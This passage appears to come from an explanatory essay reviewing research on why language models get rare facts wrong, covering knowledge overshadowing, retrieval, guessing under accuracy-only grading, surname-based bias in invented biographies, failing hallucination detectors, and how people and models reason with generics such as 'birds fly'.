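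People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest supporting documents in the training data, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without the documents that supported a sample of the answers. Accuracy fell sharply on the sampled questions that had many supporting documents, but hardly changed on those that had few, because the first model had mostly got those wrong too. This is good evidence that the documents themselves cause the higher accuracy.

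Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found the same pattern with a simpler measure, the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions such as who directed a particular film, and tested ten models on it. On the 4,000 questions about the least viewed subjects, a model with 20 billion weights got 16% right and the much larger GPT-3 got 19%. Kandpal and colleagues were more positive about size, since they found that accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights. But they extrapolated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ weights, over five million times as many as it had, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 supporting documents.

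Neither study measured confidence. Mallen and colleagues noticed that models often gave the most common answer to questions with few possible answers, such as "red" when asked for a colour. Displacement would produce this pattern, but the most common answer is also a sensible guess when a model hasn't learned the correct one.

### Looking rare facts up

Retrieval gives a model a second source of facts by searching for passages related to the question and adding them to the prompt. When Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 one Wikipedia passage per question, its answer changed from wrong to right on 17% of the questions and from right to wrong on 10%. The passage contained the right answer in 88% of the first group but only 14% of the second. Retrieval helped most with obscure subjects. For famous ones, GPT-3 usually answered correctly without it, and a bad passage could mislead the model. The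 researchers therefore used retrieval only for subjects below a popularity threshold. Their best result with this approach was 46.5% of PopQA questions answered correctly, 5.3 percentage points more than any method that treated all subjects alike.

Search programs can also have trouble with rare names. Older ones, such as BM25, match words, while newer ones compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In *RPDR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often the top ten passages for a PopQA question included the answer.

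| Search program | Rare subjects | Frequent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches words) | 62.6% | 53.8% |
| Contriever (embeddings) | 52.3% | 80.0% |
| NV-Embed (embeddings, larger model) | 55.0% | 89.9% |
| RPDR (Contriever with extra training) | 74.5% | 81.3% |

The ordinary embedding programs easily beat word matching on frequent subjects but lost to it on rare ones. RPDR's extra training on about 22,000 generated questions about rare subjects helped most with easily confused names, such as John X and John XIX. The weakness on rare names therefore came at least partly from training rather than from embeddings as such.

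### What newer models store

Larger models do recall more rare facts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked the references against publication databases. The topics ranged from broad ones with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50. For 16 models of known size, this formula explained 60% of the variation in quality, which they scored from 0 to 1:

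quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of weights, S is the number of publications on the topic, σ is the sigmoid, and the other letters are fitted constants. In a linear version of the fit, ten times as many weights added about 0.22 to the score within the Llama family, and ten times as many publications added about 0.08 across families. By these figures, ten times as many weights raises the score about as much as 600 times as many publications.

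Smith and colleagues suggest that a model has to store more facts than it has separate dimensions, so the facts overlap and interfere with each other. The model can recall a fact if the fact's signal is stronger than this interference. The signal grows as the fact appears more often, and the interference shrinks as the model gets larger. The formula is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

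The effect of popularity varies between models. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), 37% of DeepSeek V3.2's statements about obscure subjects were correct, compared with 48% of its statements about prominent ones. For Llama 4 Scout, the figures were 46% and 43%.

Calderon and colleagues tested separately whether models had stored a fact and whether they could recall it. Their results suggest that missing knowledge is not the main reason leading models fail on rare facts. The share of facts these models had stored was only a few percentage points lower for rare facts than for popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. The models also had trouble with reversed questions. A model might have stored the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to say which band played its first gig there, although it could pick the band from a list as easily as the club.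 Reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. All the facts came from Wikipedia, so these results may not hold for facts that appear only on a few obscure web pages.

A model that fails to recall a fact has not necessarily replaced it with a common one. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing for replacement, with 1,094 questions about details on which published sources disagree. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52% of the questions, only one for 45%, and neither, or something false, for 2%.

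Pan and colleagues then counted the web documents that supported each account. Where the more common account had more documents, models failed less often but gave only one account more often. Where the less common account had more documents, models gave both accounts more often. We would expect this pattern if common accounts crowd out rare ones. But leaving out an account is a milder failure than giving a false answer, and the document counts come from a public web collection, which may differ from the models' training data.

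Ordinary training gives common answers two advantages, according to a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*. A fact's average effect on the weights is proportional to how often it appears in the training data, and a model can often reduce its loss on a rare fact by predicting something typical. If asked about a person born in eighteenth-century France, for example, it may predict "peasant". Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before choosing one, so a rare but correct answer may never appear even if the model gives it some probability. The survey cites a medical study in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even though the prompt listed the patient's signs and symptoms. Common diseases may have displaced the rare ones, or the models may have learned too little about the rare ones to identify them.

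### Knowledge overshadowing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) set out to measure displacement directly in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. In their opening example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea answers "Kim Jong Un". They call this *knowledge overshadowing* because "North Korea" influenced the answer more than "singer" did.

Their definition compares two groups of training statements that share most of their words. Let X be the shared words, "A famous ... in North Korea is". In the popular group, X appears with a distinctive word a, for instance "leader", and the answer is A, Kim Jong Un. In the rare group, X appears with b, "singer", and the answer is B, a singer's name. Overshadowing happens when the model receives X with b and still answers A. The *relative hallucination rate* is

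R = P(A | X, b) / P(A | X, a)

Suppose a model names Kim in 90% of its answers about leaders and 45% of its answers about singers. R is the singer rate divided by the leader rate, which is 0.5 here. An R of 1 would mean that changing "leader" to "singer" had no effect on how often the model named Kim. Dividing by the leader rate keeps R from looking low merely because the model has not learned the popular fact. R does not count other errors, such as an invented singer.

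The *relative popularity* P is the number of popular statements divided by the number of rare ones. The *relative length* L is the length of the whole question divided by the length of its distinctive part. By the paper's count, the shared words here are six tokens long and "singer" is one, so L is 7. Zhang and colleagues found that R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each, and also with the logarithm of model size S:

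R = α log(P/P₀), R = β log(L/L₀), R = γ log(S/S₀)

The remaining letters are fitted constants. Raising the popularity ratio from 5 to 10 adds as much to R as raising it from 50 to 100.

To control these quantities exactly, the researchers trained models on meaningless sequences of tokens. They varied P from 2:1 to 100:1, L from 1:1 to 100:1, and model size from 160 million to 13 billion weights. Each ratio stayed at 5:1 while they varied another quantity. The training data always included the rare statements, so the models had seen every exception they got wrong. The paper describes this as pretraining from scratch, but its appendix describes fine-tuning Llama-2 on the artificial data, so at least some of the larger models may have already been trained on ordinary text.

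*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, gives figures for a similar experiment. The table shows the relative hallucination rate at four popularity ratios.

| Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 46.6% | 74.2% | 92.6% | 95.8% |
| Pythia, 410 million | 57.4% | 76.3% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
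| Pythia, 1 billion | 38.9% | 80.3% | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 66.3% | 71.1% | 87.8% | 88.2% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 63.4% | 85.1% | 87.0% | 92.7% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100% |

Popularity had a large effect in every model. At 100:1, Llama-2 answered as if the distinctive words were not there. The effect of model size is much less clear. Llama-2 had the highest average, but it also differs from the Pythia models in design and earlier training. Within the Pythia family, the average over the four ratios was about the same at 160 million weights (77%) as at 1.4 billion (78%), but at 100:1 the smallest model did worse than the largest.

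Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned models on sentences about invented facts. In one set, five events took place in Dubai and a sixth in Istanbul. The regular answer is "Dubai", and overshadowing means that the model gives it for the sixth event too. Other sets dealt with dates, gender, negation, logic, arithmetic comparisons and altered proverbs. The lines fitted to meaningless sequences predicted the overshadowing rates in these tests with an average error of 8.0% of the actual rate. In the 2024 experiments on locations, Llama-2's overshadowing rate rose from 51% at a ratio of 10:1 to 74% at 100:1.

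Zhang and colleagues (2024) also found that stronger weight decay increased the rate of these errors. It had the same effect in the linear networks that forgot what they had learned about flightless birds.

To explain the law, the group derived a bound on how badly a model can do on new examples of popular facts. The bound tightens as P and L grow, so popular facts should generalize better. Because the bound applies only to popular facts, it doesn't show that the model must get rare ones wrong. A model with enough capacity to store the rare facts separately could get them right.

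### Does the law apply to frontier models?

For the leading models of early 2025, Zhang and colleagues offer only individual examples. When a short question asked about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o correctly gave a 0% chance that the cat was alive. When they described the box at greater length, it answered 50%, which is the answer to the standard puzzle with a live cat. DeepSeek-V3 attributed a lesser-known paper on scaling laws to Kaplan, who wrote a famous one. These answers fit the theory, but one prompt each can't show how often such errors occur.

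Such examples do not always show that the model had a rare fact to displace. OLMo, an open model with public training data, included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio in a list of outstanding female AI scientists. The 2024 paper counted 431 relevant mentions for men in the training data and none for women, so missing knowledge could explain much of this error. OLMo also named Einstein when asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for relativity. This is a better example of displacement because the word "not" was in the prompt and the training data had only about 1.6 affirmative mentions for every negative one.

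The claim that larger models overshadow more is the hardest to reconcile with newer results. In Pan and colleagues' test, the version of Qwen3.5 with 2 billion weights gave both accounts on 2% of questions, gave only one on 17% and failed on 81%. The version with 397 billion weights gave both on 32%, gave only one on 59% and failed on 9%. Among questions on which the model gave at least one account and nothing false, the share with both rose from 9% to 35%. The larger model was therefore less likely to leave out the second account, even though it gave only one account on more questions overall. Badhe and colleagues also cite research in which models with little capacity favoured general rules and larger ones stored more individual facts.

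These studies don't measure R, so a large model could recall more rare facts overall and still tend to give the common answer when it fails. But R can hardly rise much above 1, so a straight line in the logarithm of size must level off somewhere, and experiments on models with up to 13 billion weights cannot show where. Nobody outside the companies that train frontier models knows the popularity ratios in their training data, and the experiments did not cover models that reason before answering. The effect of popularity probably carries over to frontier models in direction, if not in its exact slope, but the effect of size probably doesn't.

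### Subtracting the common answer

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy, CoDA, which changes how a model chooses its words and needs no further training. It hides one word of the question at a time and compares the model's output probabilities with and without that word. If the word seems to have had too little influence, CoDA scores each plausible answer y by

score(y) = log p(y | full question) − log p(y | question with the word hidden)

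When asked about a famous African researcher in machine learning, one model answered "Yoshua Bengio", who is Canadian. CoDA is a form of *contrastive decoding*, which chooses words by the difference between two sets of log probabilities, in this case with and without the word "African" in the question. Suppose the model gives Bengio a probability of 50% with the word and 60% without it, for a score of ln(0.5/0.6) ≈ −0.18. If it gives an African researcher 10% with the word and 1% without it, that researcher scores ln(0.1/0.01) ≈ 2.3, so CoDA chooses the African researcher instead of Bengio.

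The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers from two models with about seven billion weights each.

| Test | Llama-2 | Llama-2 with CoDA | Mistral | Mistral with CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbs with a requested unusual ending | 28.8% | 41.9% | 31.3% | 42.5% |
| Passages edited to contradict known facts | 8.5% | 26.8% | 12.6% | 27.7% |
| Dates of invented events | 41.4% | 65.0% | 39.5% | 61.2% |
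| Meaningless sequences | 20.8% | 46.8% | 21.6% | 49.5% |

These are large gains, though the models still got more than half the answers wrong on every test except the one on dates. The first two tests concern instructions and passages that conflict with what a model has learned, rather than rare facts in its memory. Sampling several answers and asking the model to choose the most consistent one lowered the score in six of the eight comparisons, probably because the common answer also dominates the samples. CoDA lowered Llama-2's scores by between one and two points on two general tests of knowledge and common sense.

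Subtraction can also overcorrect, because it removes the prior along with the error. In the imaginary world of 100 species, 76% of stubby-winged birds fly. Hiding the wings raises the probability of "flies" to 97%, so "flies" scores −0.24 while "flightless" scores about 2.1. The formula would therefore give "flightless" and be wrong about three times out of four. CoDA thus depends on its test for when to subtract, which is weak. The test predicted hallucinations with 18 to 53% accuracy, depending on the model and task, though asking the models whether they were confident did far worse.

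### Why models guess

Many wrong answers about rare facts are guesses, not common facts substituted for rare ones. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. These were guesses, because no regularity predicts a person's birthday.

Their explanation begins with a test that mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones. A language model can take this test by accepting every statement whose probability exceeds a threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model generates false statements at a rate at least about twice its error rate on the test, provided there are many more possible false statements than true ones. If someone's birthday never appeared in training, nothing distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so the model will do badly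 on the test and must also generate false dates. For birthdays, the resulting bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of those examples whose subject appears in no other example, and δ measures miscalibration. With a billion examples and s at 20%, the two middle terms together subtract only about one percentage point. The bound holds with at least 99% probability.

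A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" whenever it is unsure. This makes δ in the formula large, because the model no longer imitates its training text. Further training could teach this habit, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with even a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know".

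One proposal is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold t. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining scores zero. A model with confidence p then expects to score p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) by answering, which is positive only if p is above t. With t at 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 76% sure the stubby-winged bird flies would expect to lose 1.4 points by answering, so it should abstain. But a model that is 97% sure a penguin flies would still answer. Better grading can discourage guesses the model is unsure of, but it does little when a common fact has displaced a rare one and the model is highly confident in the result.

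## Surnames and birthplaces: false answers that look certain

Surnames can cause false answers even from a model that abstains when its confidence is low. Many people whose surname ends in "-kov" were born in Russia, so a model may confidently give a Russian birthplace for someone with such a surname when it has no information about them, even if they were born elsewhere. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* tests this with invented people, which lets the researchers set exactly how reliable the pattern is.

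### Twenty thousand invented people

The researchers gave each of 20,000 people a first name, a middle name, a surname and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They linked each surname to one value of an attribute, such as a particular birth city. Each person got the value linked to their surname with probability ρ, and otherwise got a value picked at random from all the possible ones. The regularity is that people have the value linked to their surname, and the exceptions are people who don't.

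Models similar to GPT-2 were trained on 50 short biographies of each of 10,000 people, then on questions and answers about 5,000 of them. The other 5,000 were used to test recall. Another 10,000 people had no biographies in the training data, so the models could not learn their attributes.

Suppose there are 200 possible birth cities. The best prediction for a stranger gives the surname's city a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/200. At ρ = 0.9, this is just over 90%, and each other city gets 0.05%. At ρ = 0, every city gets 0.5%. If the researchers made 1,000 more people in the same way with ρ = 0.9, the prediction would give the surname's city a probability of about 90% each time, and that city would be right for about 900 people and wrong for about 100. Like the one-weight bird network, the prediction would be well calibrated but would not identify the exceptions.

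About 1,000 of the 10,000 people with biographies are also exceptions at ρ = 0.9. A model can get these people right, but only by memorizing the birth cities it has seen for them. Memorizing individuals reduces the average loss less when the pattern is strong, because a model that uses only the surname already has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.85 at ρ = 0.9, compared with 5.3 at ρ = 0. But its loss on each exception is 7.6, so training still pushes the model strongly to memorize those people.

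The trained models did rely on surnames when asked about strangers. As ρ rose, their answers matched the surname's value more and more often.

### Detecting answers about strangers

The researchers then tested whether standard methods could detect made-up answers. They asked models for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data and of strangers created by changing those people's middle names. They counted every answer about a stranger as a hallucination, even if it was the most reasonable guess, so the test measures how well a detector separates recalled answers from inferred ones. This differs slightly from separating right answers from wrong ones.

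Three of the detectors use the model's output probabilities. Perplexity is the inverse of the answer's probability, averaged over its tokens. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, and window entropy does the same over a short stretch of text. The table shows what an ideal model would produce in the 200-city example if each city were one token and the model recalled known people with 99% confidence.

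| Person | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1.01 | 0.11 |
| Stranger, ρ = 0 | 200 | 5.3 |
| Stranger, ρ = 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.85 |

Two other detectors use the model's internal computations. One computes a score from the model's attention patterns. The other is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognize hallucinations from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

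Some of these methods worked well at ρ = 0, but their performance fell sharply as ρ rose, and most were of little use at 0.9. The researchers measured this mainly by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random false answer as more suspicious than a random true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. An ideal model would still leave a small gap between known people and strangers, as the table shows, but in real models, variation in confidence from person to person probably hides it.

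The detectors also failed on SmolLM2-1.7B, an open model already trained on ordinary text, after the researchers taught it the invented biographies. The strangers in that test had randomly generated names, so the failure does not depend on strangers sharing most of their name with someone in the training data. A link between the wording of a question and the attribute it asked about had a similar effect. Perplexity detected hallucinations almost perfectly without this link but did much worse when it was strong.

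The probe's failure is more surprising than the failure of methods based on output probabilities, because a model's hidden states could in principle show whether a name is familiar. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence of this failure. It identifies one class of false answers whose hidden states largely overlap with those of true answers, so standard detectors miss them. The hidden states of another class form distinct clusters that detectors can find reliably.

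### Training models to say "I don't know"

Developers can train a model not to make up answers, instead of detecting them afterwards. The researchers added questions about strangers to the training data, with "I don't know" as the correct answer. They tested the models on 5,000 other strangers and 5,000 known people. The strangers' names followed the same distribution as the known people's, so a model could not succeed just by refusing to answer about unusual names.

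As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about strangers and also answered fewer questions about known people correctly. A strong surname pattern led them to answer questions about strangers that they should have refused. Nearly all their errors on known people were unnecessary refusals rather than wrong answers, so the pattern did not override facts the models had learned. One plausible explanation is that when the pattern is strong, storing facts about individuals improves a model's predictions less during training, so the model learns less about them and has more trouble distinguishing known people from strangers. The published accuracy is an average over all known people, so it doesn't show whether accuracy fell more for exceptions than for the rest.

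Models with 100 million to one billion weights all showed these declines, and the larger ones did no better. A larger model has no more information about the birthplace of someone absent from its training data, but it could have been better at recognizing which names it had seen. The biographies contain only 60,000 facts, so the largest models probably had enough capacity to store them. But even those models are tiny by current standards, and the result may not hold for models thousands of times larger.

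In a more detailed test with one medium-sized model, learning to refuse questions about some attributes did not make the model refuse questions about the others.

### Why generalizing makes strangers look familiar

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* explains these results with a simplified model based on kernel methods. Each person is a point on a sphere and has a label of +1 or −1. Two regions have a strong pattern, where 99% of labels are +1 in one and 99% are −1 in the other. Everywhere else, each label is equally likely to be +1 or −1.

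The learner fits a function f to N training examples by minimizing

(1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²

Here xᵢ is a person, yᵢ is that person's label, and λ sets how strongly regularization favours smooth functions. Confidence is the size of f(x), and a detector flags any answer whose confidence is below a threshold τ. The average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in the positive region, −0.98 in the negative region and 0 elsewhere. The table shows the confidence of three learners given a lot of training data.

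| Learner | Known person, no pattern | Stranger, no pattern | Known person, strong pattern | Stranger, strong pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularized | about 0 | about 0 | about 0.98 | about 0.98 |
| Pure memorizer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Memorizes and generalizes | 1 | about 0 | 1 | about 0.98 |

The regularized learner converges on the average label everywhere. It does not retain the random labels it was trained on, and where the labels follow a pattern, it gives confident wrong answers for the known exceptions.

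The pure memorizer uses a kernel so narrow that each training example affects only the prediction for that person. It is easy to check because its confidence is 1 for everyone it has seen and 0 for everyone else. But it cannot predict anything about a new person, even when the pattern is 99% reliable.

The learner in the last row combines a broad kernel, which picks up the pattern, with a narrow spike at each training example, which stores that person's label. The spikes work like the private memory in the models of a rule with random facts. This learner gets every known exception right, but it is almost as confident about a stranger in a patterned region as about someone it has memorized. The researchers prove that any threshold below 0.98 fails to flag strangers in those regions. If a detector cannot distinguish 0.98 from 1, and patterned regions cover 90% of the sphere, its AUROC is only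 0.55.

The theorem does not cover thresholds between 0.98 and 1, which would separate the two groups in this idealized case. It also applies to neural networks only when they are so wide that they behave like kernel methods, and ordinary networks learn features in ways these do not. The basic argument is still convincing for any detector that relies on confidence in the answer. When the pattern is strong, a learner that generalizes should be confident about people it did not see in training, since it will be right about 99% of them. A separate signal for whether a person appeared in training could still work, though the failed probes suggest one is not easy to find.

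### Wikipedia as a stand-in for ρ

Nobody sets ρ in real training data, so the researchers needed a substitute to test larger models. They used SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, and asked each model every question ten times. They then measured how often the people, places and organizations in the question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's most common answer:

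J = articles that mention both / articles that mention either

They sorted the questions into five groups by J. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, they measured confidence by the model's own rating from 1 to 5 and by the share of the ten answers that agreed. Both rose with J. They tested the same detectors as before on two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. Every detector got worse as J rose, and most were barely better than guessing in the highest-J group.

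This is a weak stand-in for ρ. Names can appear together because they are really connected, as Paris and France are, and J does not distinguish these connections from misleading ones. The groups also include right answers, so confidence could rise with J partly because accuracy does. That objection applies less to the detector results because AUROC compares right and wrong answers within each group. Wikipedia is also only a small part of the training data, and the researchers did not change how often names appeared together to test whether the answers changed.

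The main example is also ambiguous. When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, a model answered the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. "Computer scientist" has a J of 0.0785 with the ACM and 0.0099 with the Academy, which fits the idea that a general association displaced the specific fact. But Adve's own name also has a higher J with the ACM (0.0006 against 0.0002), so the error could come from information about her rather than from a pattern about computer scientists.

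### Real names

Real names predict nationality fairly well. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) reports that language models scored up to 0.776 when choosing among 99 nationalities. That score does not directly estimate ρ, because a model may recognize a person instead of inferring nationality from the name.

In *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026), a model recalled famous people with the same name before predicting a person's nationality. This helped with many names but introduced errors when the famous people came from a different country. For instance, the model labeled the Haitian Guy Joseph Bonnet and the Algerian Riad Hammadou as French. A different prompting method, without the recall step, gave the correct nationality for both, so the regularity led to a wrong answer even though the right one was available.

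A name can also override information in the prompt. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) describes a case in which Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023–24, was told that Li Wei lived in Russia but answered according to the cultural origin of the name. This is a clear case of overgeneralization, but one example doesn't show how common the error is.

Other evidence suggests that models do not generally replace unfamiliar names with more common kinds. *NameBERT* (2026) examined GPT-4o's answers to 1,041 SimpleQA questions whose answer was a person's name. The names in its wrong answers suggested much the same distribution of nationalities as the correct names. This comparison could miss substitutions in opposite directions that cancel out, and it tests whether a model invents typical names, not whether it infers too much from a real one. Still, it should have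 revealed a strong general preference for English names.

### Certain and wrong about known facts

The strangers were invented, so the models had no facts about them to recall. Two studies from 2025 instead looked for confident errors on facts that models could recall. Both counted a fact as known only if the model gave exactly the right answer in all six attempts, one using the most likely token at each step and five with some randomness. Three small open models met this standard on about two-thirds of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and about a third of those in Natural Questions, a collection of search queries.

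In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) then put the known questions into new prompts. In one, a child asked for help with a school project, and in the other, which contained a few typing errors, two students prepared for a test. Between 10 and 40% of the resulting errors came with high certainty. They measured certainty by the first token's probability, by the margin, and by how much repeated answers varied in meaning. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of both.

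The later study by Simhi and colleagues, which used a wider range of ordinary prompts, found that a similar share of errors were made with high certainty. Mistral-7B made high-certainty errors, as measured by probability, on roughly 0.9% of the TriviaQA questions it knew and 3.6% of those it knew from Natural Questions.

These errors were partly systematic. In the earlier study, the instruction-tuned Mistral's high-certainty errors on TriviaQA overlapped by 36% between the two prompts, compared with 8% for random samples of its errors. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, also made confidence less informative. The original model assigned a probability of at least 0.5 to about a fifth of its wrong answers, while the tuned model assigned at least 0.9 to about a fifth of its own.

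Simhi and colleagues checked their definition of knowing by adjusting the models' hidden states in a direction associated with correct answers. This corrected 13 to 21% of errors on known facts but only 5 to 7% of errors on facts the models had never answered correctly. The difference supports the definition, although most errors on known facts remained. Probes detected high-certainty errors better than confidence-based methods did, so probes do not fail on every confident error, even though they fail on strong surname patterns.

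Neither study tested whether a regularity caused the errors, and some may be confusions between similar words, such as "pentahedron" and "pentagon".

### What counts as knowing

The share of errors that models make despite knowing the answer depends heavily on how knowledge is defined. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as accessible if a model gets it right under any of a set of rewordings, instructions or sampling settings. By this standard, 62% of the wrong answers from two small models concerned accessible facts. But for the typical question in this group, only 13 to 17% of the rewordings produced a right answer, depending on the model. Some of those right answers could be lucky guesses, and few such facts would pass the six-out-of-six test.

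Another 36% of the wrong answers stayed wrong under every condition, without any expression of doubt. When one of the instructions allowed the models to say "I don't know", this share fell to 4%, because the models expressed uncertainty at least once on most of these questions. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed an average of 50% of the remaining errors, compared with 34% of the persistent errors when the models had no such instruction.

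Using their own test of what a model has stored, Calderon and colleagues attribute more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors to failures of recall.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested more recent models on 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. The researchers also asked about the deciding facts separately. The table shows each model's results at its higher reasoning setting.

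| Model | Wrong scientist | Wrong when both separate answers were right | Share of errors with both separate answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.3% | 6.3% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2% | 2.6% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45% |

Gemini's low error rate may be partly due to its role in writing the questions. None of these four models made any errors when the prompt included both scientists' profiles, so they could compare the facts when given them.

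Hu and colleagues suggest that common associations override the deciding fact, but they could not observe how often those associations appeared in training. A simple preference for famous people does not explain the errors, because the wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of all questions but in only 45 to 57% of those that models got wrong. An association with a particular award or university could still explain them.

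The same study has clearer examples of regularities overriding visible information. For instance, people usually walk short distances, so many models advise walking to a car wash 50 metres away, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, error rates ranged from 4% for Gemini to 36% for DeepSeek without its reasoning mode.

The researchers did not measure these larger models' confidence. When Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, answered the scientist questions, detectors based on uncertainty had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.58, and detectors based on hidden states reached 0.57 to 0.66. A checker that compared each answer with both scientists' full profiles reached 0.99.

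## Language models reasoning from "birds fly" to penguins

Linguists call sentences like "birds fly" *generics*. A generic states a regularity about a kind of thing without a word such as "all", "most" or "some", and it can be true despite exceptions. "Birds fly" is true even though penguins don't, but "all birds fly" is false because of them. The generic "people walk short distances" is also true, but it is bad advice for someone who wants to wash their car at a nearby car wash. The training text of language models contains many generics and plenty about penguins, so it covers both the regularity and the exception.

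### Why "most" is not the rule

People do not judge generalizations such as "birds fly" solely by what proportion of the category has the property. Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg (2011), in *Do all ducks lay eggs?*, give examples that rule out reading "birds fly" as "most birds fly". People accept "ducks lay eggs", although only mature females do, and "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although more than 99% of mosquitoes do not. They reject "Canadians are right-handed", although most Canadians are. A threshold lower than "most" does not explain these judgments either. Every duck that lays eggs is female, so any threshold that allows "ducks lay eggs" also allows "ducks are female", which people reject.

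A second statistic, *cue validity*, explains some of these judgements. It measures how strongly a property suggests that something belongs to the kind. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, use a formula that Soo Hyun Ryu and colleagues fitted to people's ratings:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

A is how acceptable the generic is, from −3 (definitely reject) to 3 (definitely accept). P is how likely a member of the kind is to have the property, in percent. C is cue validity, also from −3 to 3. Suppose 1% of mosquitoes carry malaria. An insect with malaria is very probably a mosquito, so C is high, say 2.5. A is then about 1.1, so the formula correctly predicts that people accept "mosquitoes carry malaria".

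Now suppose 90% of Canadians are right-handed and C is −2.5, because most right-handed people live elsewhere. A is again about 1.1, but people reject the generic "Canadians are right-handed". Prevalence and cue validity together explain only 55% of the variation in people's ratings. Part of the rest seems to depend on whether the property is *characteristic*, meaning that it comes from the nature of the kind, as laying eggs does for ducks but right-handedness does not for Canadians.

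### Concluding that Polly flies

Generics let people draw conclusions about individuals they know little about. *Penguins Don't Fly* (Allaway, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which someone who knows only that Polly is a bird can conclude that Polly flies, but should withdraw the conclusion on learning that Polly is a penguin. This is *default reasoning*. Logicians call it non-monotonic because new information can overturn a conclusion, whereas in deductive logic a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added.

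In the imaginary world of 100 bird species, Polly has a 97% chance of flying if we know only that Polly is a bird, and no chance if we also know that Polly is a penguin. The chance for any other bird stays at 97%. A good reasoner therefore changes its answer about Polly but keeps "birds fly". A reasoner can get this wrong in two opposite ways. It can overgeneralize and conclude that Polly the penguin flies, or it can give up "birds fly" because of penguins.

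### "All ducks lay eggs"

People sometimes treat a generic statement as if it had no exceptions. Leslie and colleagues asked 56 people to answer yes or no to statements in three forms, such as "ducks lay eggs", "all ducks lay eggs" and "some ducks lay eggs". Each person saw each property in only one form.

| Type of property | Example | Accepted without "all" | Accepted with "all" |
|---|---|---|---|
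| Characteristic, nearly every member has it | Tigers have stripes | 96% | 78% |
| Characteristic, only a minority has it | Lions have manes | 85% | 51% |
| Common but not characteristic | Cars have radios | 82% | 13% |
| Rare but dangerous | Pit bulls maul children | 77% | 14% |

Every statement with "all" in this table is false, but people accepted those about characteristic properties far more often than the others. This result is called the *generic overgeneralization effect*. Khemlani, Leslie and colleagues reported it earlier, in *Do ducks lay eggs?* (2007), with fewer examples. The proposed explanation is that generics express the mind's default way of generalizing, and that people judge the easier statement without "all" because checking every member of a kind takes effort.

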